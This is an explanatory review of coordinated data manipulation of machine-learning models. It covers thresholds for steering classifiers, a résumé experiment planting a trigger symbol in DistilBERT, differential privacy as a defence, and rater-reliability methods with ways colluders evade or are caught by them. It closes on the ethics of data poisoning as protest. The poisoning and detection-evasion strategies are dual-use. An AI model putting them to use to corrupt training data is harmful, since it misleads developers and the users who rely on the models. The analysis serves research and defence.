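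A collective may also want a model to ignore something. Creators of videos, for example, may not want length to affect how a platform ranks their work. In this strategy, which the paper calls erasing a signal, members leave their features as they are and change their labels to the one that would be most likely without the unwanted information. Let τ measure how much that information changes the probabilities of the labels, on average. Then

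S ≥ 1 − (2(1 − c)/c) · τ.

To guarantee 90% success, a collective needs 2% of the population if τ is 0.001, 17% if τ is 0.01, and 67% if τ is 0.1. Members must also know which label would be most likely without the information. No member can work that out from a single data point, but a large collective can estimate it by pooling its members' data.

### Steering a model's parameters

Hardt and colleagues extend the theory to models that a firm trains by adjusting parameters to reduce a loss. In the simplest case the loss has a single lowest point, and training finds it. As with flipped preference labels, a collective that wants training to stop at a particular model must cancel the slope of the honest data there. If the honest data have an average slope of size G at that point, and the collective's data have a slope of size H in the opposite direction, then

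c* ≤ G / (G + H).

If the collective's slope is nine times as steep as the honest slope, 10% of the data is enough. A small collective can steer training to a model that fits the honest data nearly as well as the best model does, because G is small for that model. To move a model far from what honest people wrote, the collective needs a larger share of the data or more extreme data.

For neural networks, whose losses are more complicated, the paper proves that a collective can still steer training to a chosen model if the slopes of the loss on honest data stay small along the way. The proof assumes that members see the current model at every step and choose new data in response. Users of a public chatbot can't do this, although a company that releases a new version every few hours gives them more chances to adjust than one that retrains once a year.

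### The résumé experiment

To test the theory, Hardt and colleagues used 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten software and IT skills each person had, and kept the rest for testing. Across more than 2,000 training runs, they varied the size of the collective and what its members could change. The signal was a formatting symbol that no unaltered résumé contained. After each run, they inserted the symbol into every test résumé and counted how often the model predicted the target skill.

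When the collective could change both text and labels, it consistently controlled the prediction with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. In theory, any positive share should succeed here because ξ is zero. In practice, the model still needed dozens of examples, which shows that training on a limited dataset doesn't pick up every pattern.

When the collective could change only the text, it had to put the symbol in about 10% of the résumés that had the target skill. That came to roughly 1% of the whole dataset for database administrators, 2% for web developers and 5% for software developers. At these sizes, the model reliably included the target among a résumé's skills but didn't consistently rank it first.

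The low value of p explains this weakness. Some résumés point so clearly to another skill that the symbol can't outweigh the rest of the text. To test this explanation, the researchers assigned random labels to part of the training data, which made every skill at least somewhat likely for every résumé. Even a small fraction of random labels made the strategy much more successful at controlling the top prediction. Sincere disagreement about a political subject could have a similar effect, since it also weakens the link between a text and any one label.

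Longer training also helped the collective, as expected in theory for a classifier that gets closer to optimal. How often the symbol appeared in a résumé made little difference.

The conditions favoured the collective, because its members were a random sample of the freelancers, all followed the instructions, and the firm didn't look for unusual symbols. Later work, including *Sync or Sink* (2025) and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), extends the theory to imperfect coordination and to several collectives at once.

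### Predicting success in advance

Members of a collective can't look up ξ or Δ, because they don't see the platform's data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, derive a guarantee that the collective can calculate before it changes any data. Members pool their original data and use them as a sample of the whole population. The formula subtracts a margin for sampling error, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

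Their analysis also shows that success can grow in steps. Suppose a collective wants a car-rating platform to rate SUVs from two countries as poor, and divides its data equally between them. The leading label for SUVs from the first country is ahead of "poor" by 1% of all honest ratings, and the leading label for those from the second is ahead by 4%. If c is the collective's share of all ratings, it changes the first country's label when c/2 exceeds 0.01(1 − c), which happens at c = 2%. It changes the second country's label at 7.4%. Its success is zero below 2%, half between the two thresholds, and complete above 7.4%. The smooth formula of Hardt and colleagues would require a share of at least 33% to guarantee a success rate of 90%.

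Each kind of input has its own threshold, so a failed campaign isn't good evidence that the next one will fail. A collective that is slightly too small may have no visible effect, and adding a few members may then change the answers for a whole kind of input. When there are many kinds of input, crossing each threshold raises overall success only a little, so success seems to grow smoothly as the collective grows.

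Gauthier and colleagues also apply t, the term for an imperfect classifier, more strictly. Their guarantee holds only if the collective's lead on each kind of input exceeds t/(1 − t), so a collective with 1% of the data gets no guarantee if t is 0.011. This condition avoids the earlier formula's problem with rare signals.

On a simulated platform with a million car ratings, a collective tried to make the classifier rate certain SUVs as poor. The theoretical bound guaranteed success with about 10% of participants, but just under 5% were enough in practice. In a second test, the collective tried only to stop the classifier from rating the SUVs as excellent. It used data from 2,000 members to work out the next most likely rating for each kind of SUV, and the whole collective then submitted that rating. About 3% of participants were enough. Preventing one rating was easier than producing a particular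 one because the collective could build on honest ratings that already favoured an alternative.

Collectives with the same share of users had stronger guarantees on larger platforms. A collective of 10% has 1,000 members on a platform with 10,000 users and 100,000 on a platform with a million, where its sampling error is a tenth as large. The larger collective can mainly be more confident in its plan. This doesn't by itself show that large platforms are easier to distort.

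The guarantee assumes that members are typical of the population, which is unlikely in a political campaign. People who oppose SUVs probably own fewer of them, so their pooled data would give a poor picture of what SUV owners think. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that upper limits on success are often trivial, so a collective can use their method to confirm that it's large enough, but a platform can rarely use it to establish that a collective is too small.

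### Differential privacy as a defence

If a collective succeeds by making many small changes to a model, a firm can limit how much any one example can change it. Differential privacy, which developers use mainly to stop models from revealing personal data, does this. Under the basic definition, a training method is ε-differentially private if changing one example alters the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

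At each training step, the usual method caps the size of each example's adjustment, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total before updating the model. Clipping limits the slope H that the collective's data can create, and the noise obscures what remains. Because the firm adds the noise during training, members can't change their votes after it is added, as they can when each user's device adds the noise.

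Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, prove a bound for a collective that tries to steer a model towards a target. After T steps, with high probability, the distance to the target is at most

(1 − ηB)^T × (initial distance) + (privacy penalty).

Here η is the size of each step, and B is proportional to the coordinated share. The first term shrinks faster for a larger collective. The penalty is proportional to the noise, and in long training runs it's roughly inversely proportional to B, so halving the collective about doubles the penalty. The bound describes a best case for the collective, in which it can choose new data at every step.

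The experiments were more realistic. The team trained classifiers on photographs, handwritten digits, bank customers' records and the same résumé dataset, with values of ε from 1 to 15. In all four, stronger privacy increased the critical mass. It also reduced accuracy, though by very different amounts:

| Data | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy at ε = 15 | Accuracy at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
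| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank customers | 82% | 82% | 80% |

Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm can't rely on privacy to block a collective without making its model uncompetitive. This is convincing for photographs, where privacy nearly halved accuracy, but less clear for digits and bank records, where even strong privacy lowered it by only a few points.

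The formal guarantee is much weaker against a group than against one person. Changing k examples can alter the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^(kε), because each change can contribute its own factor of e^ε. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, measure how far the trained model falls short of the attacker's goal, and prove that changing k examples leaves at least e^(−kε) of the expected shortfall. To reduce the shortfall to a hundredth, the attacker must change at least

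k = ln(100)/ε

examples, rounded up. That is 5 examples at ε = 1 and 47 at ε = 0.1. Against 1,000 coordinated examples, the guarantee would rule out very little unless ε were around 0.001, far below the range that Solanki and colleagues tested. One user who submits 1,000 ratings weakens it just as much as 1,000 users who submit one each, unless the developer applies the limit to users instead of examples.

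These numbers are the minimum an attacker would need, and real attacks may need many more. In experiments, Ma and colleagues found that private training resisted attacks better than the theory predicted. A firm may therefore get useful protection against a collective of thousands, but it can't prove that from the privacy guarantee.

Differential privacy also suits some stages of training better than others. According to Solanki and colleagues, developers tend to apply it when they fine-tune a model already trained on public data. Used this way, it could limit the effect of distorted ratings but not of distorted public text.

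### How a small average error hides a complete failure

The collective-action results are consistent with the contamination bounds, and for an ideal classifier the two can be written as the same inequality. When a collective takes over a signal, the classifier abandons the best label on a share ξ of honest inputs. Its accuracy on those inputs falls by Δ, so its overall accuracy falls by Δξ. The winning condition c > (1 − c)Δξ is the same as

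Δξ < c/(1 − c).

The right side is the limit from the contamination model, so a collective can take over a signal if the loss in average accuracy is below that limit.

A collective with 1% of the data can lower the model's accuracy by at most just over one percentage point, but it can choose where that loss falls. It could control the model's output on texts containing any of ten phrases that each occur in 0.1% of honest texts. It could also reverse the model's answer on a subject that makes up a fifth of the data if honest opinion is split 52 to 48, because that would lower accuracy by only 0.8 points. If the split were 55 to 45, reversing the answer would lower accuracy by 2 points, which exceeds the limit.

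If the collective took over a single phrase, the classifier would be wrong on every honest input that contained it, but overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 points. That is about ten extra errors in a test with 10,000 representative questions. For a model with 90% accuracy, chance alone typically changes the number of errors on such a test by about 30.

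## The view that unreliable raters can be identified from their answers: Dawid–Skene and its successors

When several people rate the same answer, a developer can compare their votes, estimate who tends to be right, and give the others less weight. This doesn't require an answer key, because the developer can estimate both the likely labels and each rater's reliability from the votes alone. The approach works well when raters make mistakes independently. If some of them agree to vote the same way, the same calculation can wrongly score them as the most reliable raters.

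### A hidden label and an error record for each rater

The standard method comes from work on medical records. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes when the patient's true condition is unknown. The model assumes that every item has one hidden true label. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each possible vote for each possible true label. The model also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label, so one rater's mistake doesn't change the chance that another rater will make the same one.

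A confusion matrix contains more information than a single accuracy score. Suppose a lenient rater judging a chatbot's answers approves 95% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. She approves sound answers only 1.6 times as often as unsound ones, but rejects unsound answers eight times as often as sound ones, so her approval is weak evidence and her rejection is much stronger. The simpler one-coin model gives each rater a single accuracy for all labels.

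To fit the model, the developer looks for the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Since the true label is hidden, the probability of the votes on one item is a sum over all the labels it could have. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write it in essentially this form:

P(votes) = Σₖ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, vⱼ).

Here πₖ is the share of items whose true label is k, and θⱼ(k, vⱼ) is the probability that rater j casts the vote vⱼ on such an item. No simple formula gives the best values, so Dawid and Skene used expectation–maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps:

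- **The expectation step** estimates the labels from the raters. For each item and each possible label, it multiplies πₖ by the probabilities of all the votes, then rescales the results to add up to 1. An item might come out as 80% likely to be sound.
- **The maximization step** estimates the raters from the labels. It counts how often each rater cast each vote on items with each label. An item that is 80% likely to be sound counts as 0.8 of a sound item and 0.2 of an unsound one.

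The procedure can start with the majority vote as a first guess at the labels. Each round of EM revises the estimates so that the recorded votes are at least as probable as before, and the procedure ends when the estimates stop changing. Because EM never accepts estimates that make the votes less probable, it can stop at a local maximum, where the estimates fit the votes better than similar estimates would but worse than some more distant ones.

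If we swap the two labels in any solution and change every accuracy p to 1 − p, the votes are exactly as probable as before. The method therefore needs an outside assumption to choose between the two solutions, usually that raters do better than chance on average.

### Why weighing votes can beat counting them

Suppose five raters judge many answers, half of which are sound. A and B are right 90% of the time, and C, D and E are right 60% of the time. When A and B approve an answer and the others reject it, majority vote follows the three weaker raters. EM starts from the same majority votes but soon estimates that A and B are more accurate, because they agree with the consensus more often.

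| Stage | Estimated accuracy of A and B | Estimated accuracy of C, D and E | Probability that A and B are right when the other three disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one round from majority vote | 86% | 68% | 78% |
| With the true accuracies | 90% | 60% | 96% |

After one round, the estimated answer on these items switches to the one A and B gave. With the true accuracies, a vote from A multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a vote from C by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The odds in favour of A and B's answer are therefore 9²/1.5³, or 24 to 1. Across all items, majority vote gets 88% right and the weighted vote gets 93%.

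EM's result can depend on its starting point, and for a long time nobody could prove that it would end up near the truth. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) solved this in *Spectral Methods meet EM* by finding a better starting point. They divide the raters into three groups and average the votes within each group. If errors are independent, any correlation between the groups' votes must come from the true labels, so these correlations are enough to work out each group's average confusion matrix. Comparing each rater's votes with those of another group then gives a first estimate of that rater's own matrix. This is called a spectral start because it decomposes tables of correlations.

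From there, one round of EM labels every item correctly with high probability, as long as there are enough raters and items and the correct label is, on average, the most likely vote within each group. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method could manage with fewer raters. For example, if every rater is 70% accurate but rates only 1% of the items, no method with fewer than about 74 raters can avoid mislabelling a fixed share of the items.

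The guarantee matters more in theory than in practice. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, where 100 raters each labelled a fifth of 1,000 items, majority vote got 18.9% of labels wrong. EM got 7.6% wrong whether it started from majority vote or from the spectral estimate. On five real datasets, starting from the spectral estimate did slightly better than starting from majority vote on two, slightly worse on two, and the same on one. Both versions of EM beat plain majority vote on all five. For judgements of web page relevance, they lowered the error rate from 27% to 16%.

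### How two raters can outvote eight

A collective breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose ten people vote on whether each item in a long list is sound, and half the items are. Eight vote honestly and independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The other two have agreed to vote the same way as each other on every item, and they choose that vote without regard to the truth.

We can measure how well an explanation fits by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to each item's votes, then averaging over items. The score is in nats, and lower is better. If one explanation scores one nat lower than another, it makes the votes on each item about 2.7 times as probable.

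Suppose first that the hidden label is whatever the pair votes. The two are then always right, and together their votes add only ln 2 = 0.693 nats to the negative log-likelihood, because the label isn't known in advance. The eight honest votes are unrelated to this label, so each looks like a coin toss and also adds 0.693. The total is 9 × 0.693 = 6.24 nats.

Now suppose that the hidden label is the real truth. Once the label is known, an honest vote costs

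−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611 nats,

or 4.887 for all eight. The label itself adds 0.693. Because the formula sums over both possible labels, we then subtract 0.276, the average uncertainty about the label that remains after seeing the eight honest votes. That gives 5.304. The pair's votes are unrelated to the truth and cost 0.693 each, so the total is 6.69 nats.

| Cost per item, in nats | Hidden label is the pair's vote | Hidden label is the truth |
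|---|---|---|
| Eight honest votes | 5.545 | 5.304 |
| The pair's two votes | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| Total | 6.238 | 6.690 |

Maximum likelihood therefore favors the pair's explanation over the truth by 0.45 nats per item. Over 100 items, the votes are about 4 × 10¹⁹ times as probable under the pair's explanation, and the gap grows with more data. A developer who accepted that explanation would get half the labels right, compared with 82% for simple majority vote.

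The pair wins because the truth can't explain why two people always agree. Each further member who copies the vote adds 0.693 nats to the cost of the truth, while each further honest rater makes up for only 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082. In a large panel, it would take more than eight honest raters to offset each member of the collective. The balance depends heavily on how accurate the honest raters are:

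| Accuracy of honest raters | Share of colluding raters above which their shared vote fits better than the truth |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3% |
| 70% | 11% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 90% | 35% |

These shares assume that everyone rates every item. The limit approaches one half only when honest raters are almost always right, so the method is weakest on difficult questions.

### When the starting point or a prior helps

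EM does not always find the best-fitting explanation. In the example, if EM starts from the majority vote, it first estimates accuracy at about 70% for the honest raters and 64% for the pair. Its estimate for the pair falls to 60% in the next round and towards 50% in later rounds, so the pair gradually loses all influence. EM settles near the truth and labels 87% of the items correctly, more than the majority vote does.

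Adding a third colluder changes this. When all three cast the same vote against the same eight honest raters, the first round of EM estimates the trio's accuracy at 72% and the honest raters' at 68%. The trio's estimate rises to 76% and 87% in the next two rounds and ends at 100%. Majority vote would have labelled 77% of the items correctly, but EM labels only 50% correctly. Starting EM from a spectral estimate offers no guarantee here either, because it relies on the same assumption of independence.

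A prior can also help. This is an assumption about raters' accuracy that the developer adds before seeing the votes. Pullin's team introduced one partly because ordinary EM often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. In the example, a perfect score is a sign of collusion. The default prior in their software has roughly the same effect as eight earlier ratings per category, with 60% of them correct.

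A prior this weak helps only when there are few votes. In the example, it roughly cancels the pair's advantage over 20 items, but after 100 items the pair's explanation is ahead by about 20 nats. A much firmer prior would work. If the developer capped accuracy at 75%, the pair's explanation would have a loss of 6.71 nats, slightly higher than the true explanation's. But the cap would also prevent the developer from giving a real expert full weight.

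### Honest on ordinary items, coordinated on a few

Members of a political collective need to coordinate only on the topics they care about, such as a border dispute, and can rate recipes and computer code honestly. Their good record on ordinary items then gives more weight to their votes on the contested ones.

Suppose 100 people rate the same items, and 25 of them belong to a collective. On ordinary items, which make up 95% of the total, everyone is right 80% of the time. On the contested 5%, honest raters choose the better answer 60% of the time, and all the members choose the worse one. Each contested item then gets, on average, 45 votes for the better answer and 30 + 25 = 55 for the worse one.

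A developer who knew the true labels would estimate an accuracy of 79% for honest raters and 76% for members of the collective. That difference is too small to stop the weighted vote from favouring the worse answer. Once the method accepts the worse answer as the true label, the members' estimated accuracy rises to 81% and the honest raters' falls to 78%, so the members look slightly more reliable.

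The Dawid–Skene model can't represent this behaviour, because it gives each rater the same confusion matrix on every item with a given true label. Estimating a separate matrix for each subject would help, but then the members' votes on the contested subject look like the copied votes in the previous example. The developer would also have to choose the right subjects in advance.

### Reputation based on disagreement

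One response is to look for people whose votes are unusual instead of modelling how dishonest people vote. In *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) assume that most raters are honest and penalise each rater for disagreements. They count anyone whose votes don't fit the honest pattern as an adversary, including people who click the same button to save time. In three of their real datasets, between 9% and 30% of workers gave the same label to every item.

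Their first algorithm uses soft penalties. If eight people approve an answer and two reject it, each approver gets a penalty of 1/8 and each rejecter 1/2. A rater's score is their average penalty over the items on which people disagreed. The team proved that the algorithm identifies people who always give the same label, but only if the honest majority is large and accurate enough. The honest share of raters multiplied by their average accuracy must exceed one half, and a second condition becomes stricter the more often the repeated label is correct.

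Soft penalties also favor colluding raters, because each copied vote enlarges the side it joins. In the example with eight honest raters and a pair, each member of the pair receives an average penalty of 0.196 and each honest rater receives 0.201, so a developer who removed the raters with the highest penalties would remove honest raters first.

Colluders can do more damage by rating more items than honest users do. Suppose 1,000 perfectly accurate people each rate five of 1,000 items, and every item gets five of their votes. Six colluders who vote wrongly on every item would outvote them six to five each time, despite being only 0.6% of the raters. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that in such a case both majority vote and EM started from it get every label wrong. These methods therefore need an honest majority of votes on individual items, not just an honest majority of raters.

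A second algorithm, which uses hard penalties, handles this case. For each disputed item, it assigns one penalty to a rater who approved the item and one to a rater who rejected it, spreading the penalties as evenly as possible among the raters. It then sums each rater's penalties instead of averaging them. In the example, the 1,000 honest raters can receive one penalty each, while the six colluders must receive about 167 each. For every item, the algorithm then chooses the label given by whichever of the two penalized raters has fewer penalties in total. It gets every label right here, and under the team's theorem no strategy would let the six colluders corrupt more than 12 labels.

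This works because a few people did a lot of damage. A large collective whose members each rate no more than an honest user can spread the penalties as thinly as honest users do. If every item gets five honest votes, 1,000 colluders have a strategy that corrupts at least 100 labels under any method that uses only the votes. They do this by making themselves indistinguishable from a group of honest raters.

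The algorithms still helped on ordinary crowdsourced data, where removing up to ten workers from each of five datasets raised the accuracy of standard labelling methods by 9.8% on average. But those workers judged questions such as whether a document was relevant to a topic. For subjective questions, the paper defines the true label as the majority opinion of the population, so the algorithms would penalise someone who sincerely holds a minority view as if they were an unreliable rater.

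### Finding collusion in agreement rates

Comparing raters two at a time gives more information than comparing each rater with the majority. In the example with the pair, two honest raters agree on 58% of items, because both are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. An honest rater and a member of the pair agree on 50% of items, while the two members of the pair agree on all of them.

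Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, use such rates to allow for almost any behaviour by a minority. If raters j and k have average error rates eⱼ and eₖ, they agree on a given item with probability

1 − eⱼ − eₖ + 2eⱼeₖ + 2Cⱼₖ.

The last term contains the covariance Cⱼₖ, which measures how much the two raters' chances of error rise and fall together from item to item. The covariance is zero if either rater follows the one-coin model, in which a rater has the same chance of error on every item.

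This exposes the pair in the example. If the pair's votes were always correct, the honest raters would be guessing at random and should agree with one another half the time. They agree 58% of the time, so the covariance would have to be positive between every two of the eight. If the honest raters are instead 70% accurate, only the covariance between the two colluders is nonzero. The method assumes that at least n/2 + 2 of the n raters follow the one-coin model and are right more than half the time. With ten raters, that means at least seven, so only the second explanation fits the assumption.

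Under this assumption, the true error rates are the only solution, even if the remaining raters collude perfectly and choose their targets item by item. Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a case in which only half the raters follow the model and two solutions fit equally well, with the roles of the two halves swapped. The same symmetry prevents robust estimation when half the data are bad.

The method needs a lot of data. The guaranteed bound on the error in a rater's estimated accuracy shrinks only with the fourth root of the error in the agreement rates, so halving the bound requires agreement rates that are 16 times as precise. The theory also fits best when every rater rates every item. In tests on simulated and real data, the method clearly outperformed earlier ones when adversaries were present.

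In *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, Ma and Olshevsky (2020) look for a method that works when many pairs of raters have no items in common. A rater's skill is defined as 2p − 1, where p is their accuracy, so a coin tosser has a skill of 0 and a perfect rater has a skill of 1. If two independent raters agree at rate a, then 2a − 1 equals the product of their skills. The table of these values for all pairs is a rank-one matrix, because one list of skills determines every entry. In the example, the entry for two honest raters is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

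An adversary can corrupt a whole row and column of this table, so the algorithm makes a separate estimate of each rater's skill from each partner, dividing the pair's shared entry by the partner's current estimated skill. It drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest estimates, averages the rest, and repeats the process for everyone. In the example, an honest rater has seven honest partners whose entries all imply a skill of 0.4. The two colluders can produce at most two misleading estimates, so dropping two from each end removes their influence.

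The number of adversaries that Ma and Olshevsky's algorithm can tolerate depends on which raters rate the same items. When the developer assigns items at random, the proven limit falls very slowly as the number of raters grows, and is still about 16% with ten billion raters. Ma and Olshevsky also added artificial adversaries to 17 real datasets, and their algorithm was the most accurate on 16 of them. On several large datasets, it withstood adversaries who made up about half of all raters. Other methods did better on some datasets with no added adversaries. The most damaging adversaries gave some correct answers, depended heavily on one another, and rated the same items as many other raters.

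Both methods give each honest rater one accuracy for all labels. In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) return to full confusion matrices, which let a rater's accuracy vary by label. They search the table of agreement rates for raters whose rates fit a common pattern, and use this to split all raters into two groups. To decide which group is honest, they either pick the larger one or rely on a single rater they already trust. The second option can in principle handle a dishonest majority. They then merge the suspected group's answers into one vote per item instead of discarding them.

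This last step would solve the problem of the copied votes. If the developer counts the pair as one rater, explaining the votes still takes 6.24 nats per item when the pair's vote is treated as the truth, but now takes only 6.00 using the actual truth. The actual truth now fits better because the developer no longer has to explain the same vote twice.

Traganitis and Giannakis also tested the harder case of adversaries who answer honestly on the items they don't target. They simulated 60 raters and 5,000 items, with each rater labeling about a fifth of the items. Some adversaries labeled every untargeted item correctly, which made them suspiciously accurate, and the algorithm identified them almost perfectly. Others made mistakes on those items, as honest raters did. When these adversaries made up 30% of the raters and targeted only a small share of items, the algorithm put everyone in the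 same group and detected none of them. It detected them only when they were numerous or corrupted many items.

In the example with 25 members among 100 raters, two honest raters agree on 67.2% of all items, and two members agree on 69.6%. A developer would need about 1,500 items rated by both people to distinguish these rates with reasonable confidence. The difference would be obvious if the developer looked only at contested items, since members agree on all of them and honest raters agree on about half. But people who sincerely share a political view would also agree unusually often on those items.

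### Whether preference data overlap enough

All of these methods require different people to rate the same items. Preference data often contain only one rating per comparison, and a live chatbot usually writes an answer for one user, so nobody else rates it. When no two users have rated the same item, these methods cannot calculate how often users agree.

A single vote per item also leaves the Dawid–Skene model without a unique solution, however many votes the developer collects. Suppose a user approves 55% of the answers she sees. She could be a perfect judge of a chatbot whose answers are sound 55% of the time, or she could be approving 55% of answers at random. Both explanations fit her votes equally well. With more of her votes, the developer could estimate her approval rate more precisely but still couldn't tell whether she approves the right answers.

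Paid annotators are more promising, because the developer decides who rates what. If it sends each of N comparisons to r people chosen at random from a panel of n, any two of them share about

N × r(r − 1) / (n(n − 1))

comparisons. For a million comparisons, this gives:

| Size of panel | 1 rating per comparison | 2 ratings | 3 ratings | 5 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 0 | 202 | 606 | 2,020 |
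| 1,000 people | 0 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| 10,000 people | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

Telling a 58% agreement rate between two annotators from a 50% rate takes about 150 items that both have rated. With two ratings per comparison, each pair in a panel of 100 could share that many items, but pairs in a panel of 1,000 could not, even with five ratings. The larger panel's ratings would still show which individuals often disagree with everyone else. With three ratings per comparison, each of the 1,000 annotators could be checked against about 6,000 ratings from the others, which is plenty to spot a careless worker.

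Finding a small group that votes together is much harder. Two members would share only six comparisons and agree on all of them, but if honest annotators agree 58% of the time, about 4% of honest pairs would also agree on all six by chance. The panel has half a million pairs, so this would produce roughly 19,000 false alarms. A large collective would be easier to find because many of its members would agree unusually often with the same people.

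Developers could get more users to rate the same items. For platforms where people choose what to rate, Ma and Olshevsky suggest recommending extra items at random. A chatbot company could likewise show the same pair of answers to thousands of users, but it would have to link each user's votes over time. The extra votes would also cost money or try users' patience, and they could have been used to cover more questions.

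Another option is to group similar comparisons, for example by checking each user's votes against the predictions of a reward model trained on everyone's votes. Users can then be compared even if they never rated the same items. But the training data includes the collective's votes, so honest users will look unreliable on any subject where the collective cast most of the votes.

A collective of live users can also evade detection through assigned comparisons if its members rate all of them honestly and save their coordinated votes for conversations they start and steer themselves. The developer would then have the most evidence about their behaviour on the items they rate honestly.

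## The view that mass distortion is political participation

Methods for detecting unreliable raters assume that every answer has a true label, so they treat anyone who repeatedly departs from it as careless or hostile. Some researchers and activists reject both that assumption and the word "attack". They argue that people whose writing and ratings make a model possible may use those contributions to bargain. Voting theory offers a separate argument that a user who exaggerates on a political question looks more like a tactical voter than a saboteur.

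### Data as a bargaining tool

In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) set out in full the Northwestern proposal to use data as a bargaining chip. They define data leverage as the power people gain because computing technologies depend on data that people produce. On this view, every like, click, rating and post is unpaid labour, but companies keep the profits and decide how to use the data. A group that can make a company's product worse, or a rival's better, can bargain for more privacy, stronger labour rights or a share of the proceeds. In an earlier survey that they cite, half of respondents were interested in stopping or changing their use of a technology to protest against its maker, and 30% were already doing so.

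Their three tactics differ in who bears the cost and where they are weak:

| Tactic | What people do | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Withhold or delete their data | The company, and the strikers, who get worse service | A small strike hardly affects a company with plenty of data |
| Data poisoning | Contribute false or harmful data | The company and its other users | The company may detect and delete the data |
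| Conscious data contribution | Give useful data to a competitor | The company, through competition | The competitor may lack the capital to catch up |

A model improves much more from its first examples than from later ones. A small strike, in which users withhold their data, therefore does little damage, but giving data to a rival can help it a lot. About 20% of a system's users could give a competitor around 80% of the best achievable performance. Poisoning can also work with few participants, and a group could offer the "antidote" in exchange for a concession. But Vincent and colleagues call poisoning "inherently deceptive" and rate its legal and ethical problems as the most serious of the three tactics. They add that if the company finds and deletes the false data, the poisoning becomes a strike.

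In the best-known apparent success, users left a service instead of feeding it false data. MIT Technology Review reported that millions of people left WhatsApp for competitors such as Signal and Telegram in January 2021, after Facebook announced that it would share WhatsApp data with the rest of the company, and that Facebook delayed the change.

### The case for civil disobedience

Three researchers at Monash University go further in a 2026 article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff. They write that philosophers have long accepted that people may justifiably break the law when lawful practices produce serious injustice. AI companies operate with state approval, but the researchers say they may be infringing rights, including privacy, copyright, secure work, good education, and social and sexual safety. If so, they argue, data poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience.

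Their grievances include mass unemployment, threats to elections, suicide, child abuse, isolation and environmental damage. In Britain, critics describe generative AI as "industrial scale theft" from a creative sector worth £124.6 billion that provides more than 2.4 million jobs. The paper compares poisoning to the bus boycott that followed Rosa Parks's refusal to sit at the back of a bus in Alabama, and to workplace sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls.

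Others had already defended poisoning as protection. Thomson, a lecturer in digital media, suggested in 2023 that poisoning may be an answer to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* announces a protective tool that subtly alters images to make it harder for criminals to turn them into deepfakes or abuse material. So the technique isn't wrong in itself. But a collective that distorts a chatbot's answers affects everyone who uses it, while altering one's own photograph mainly obstructs people who misuse it.

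Defenders of civil disobedience usually also have to show that lawful means have failed. Reis (2025) makes part of that case in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, arguing that governments have little incentive to restrain large AI companies because they gain national power from them, so pressure must also come from below. But Reis is writing about engineers and researchers inside AI laboratories, and proposes that they reflect and organize, which requires no deception.

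### Where the analogy strains

The Monash paper quotes the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience "one of the stabilising devices of a constitutional system". In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defines it strictly, as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change law or policy. Those who commit it act openly and are willing to accept the legal consequences, which shows the majority that they still respect the legal order as a whole.

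A collective can only partly meet the condition of openness. Its organizers can publish their aims, and some campaigns, such as Poison Fountain, recruit in public. But each false post or vote works only if the developer believes it is sincere, whereas everyone on the bus could see what Parks was doing. If members marked their votes as protests, the developer could discard them, and the campaign would become a data strike. A strike fits the analogy with civil disobedience better in most respects, except that it's usually legal and so isn't disobedience.

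Members of a collective also risk little. A company can close their accounts for breaking its terms, and prosecutors might conceivably bring charges, but some developers may never learn who took part because they separate feedback from users' identities before training on it. Poisoners also give up less than the Montgomery boycotters, who went without buses for 13 months, because they can keep using the chatbot and may even avoid the subject they have distorted.

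The most serious difficulty is harm to bystanders, which the Monash researchers acknowledge. People trust AI systems too much even when the output is poor, so poisoning could add to the harms it protests against. Vincent and colleagues mention systems that support medical decisions, block hate speech or help disabled people. They also expect that vandalizing Wikipedia to hurt AI companies would do far more harm than good, because it would mislead readers across the world and damage organizations that nobody meant to target. Ali Alkhatib, a researcher interviewed by MIT Technology Review, wondered whether poisoning would just make more work for content moderators and the people who clean and label training data.

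Ordinary strikes also hurt bystanders, and democracies tolerate them. But passengers in a rail strike know the trains have stopped and can make other plans, while a patient who gets a distorted answer about a drug has no warning. How much this counts against a campaign depends on its aim. An effort to degrade a model on every topic could affect medical advice. One that shifts answers about the minimum wage probably wouldn't, but it would still mislead people who wanted a fair account of that issue.

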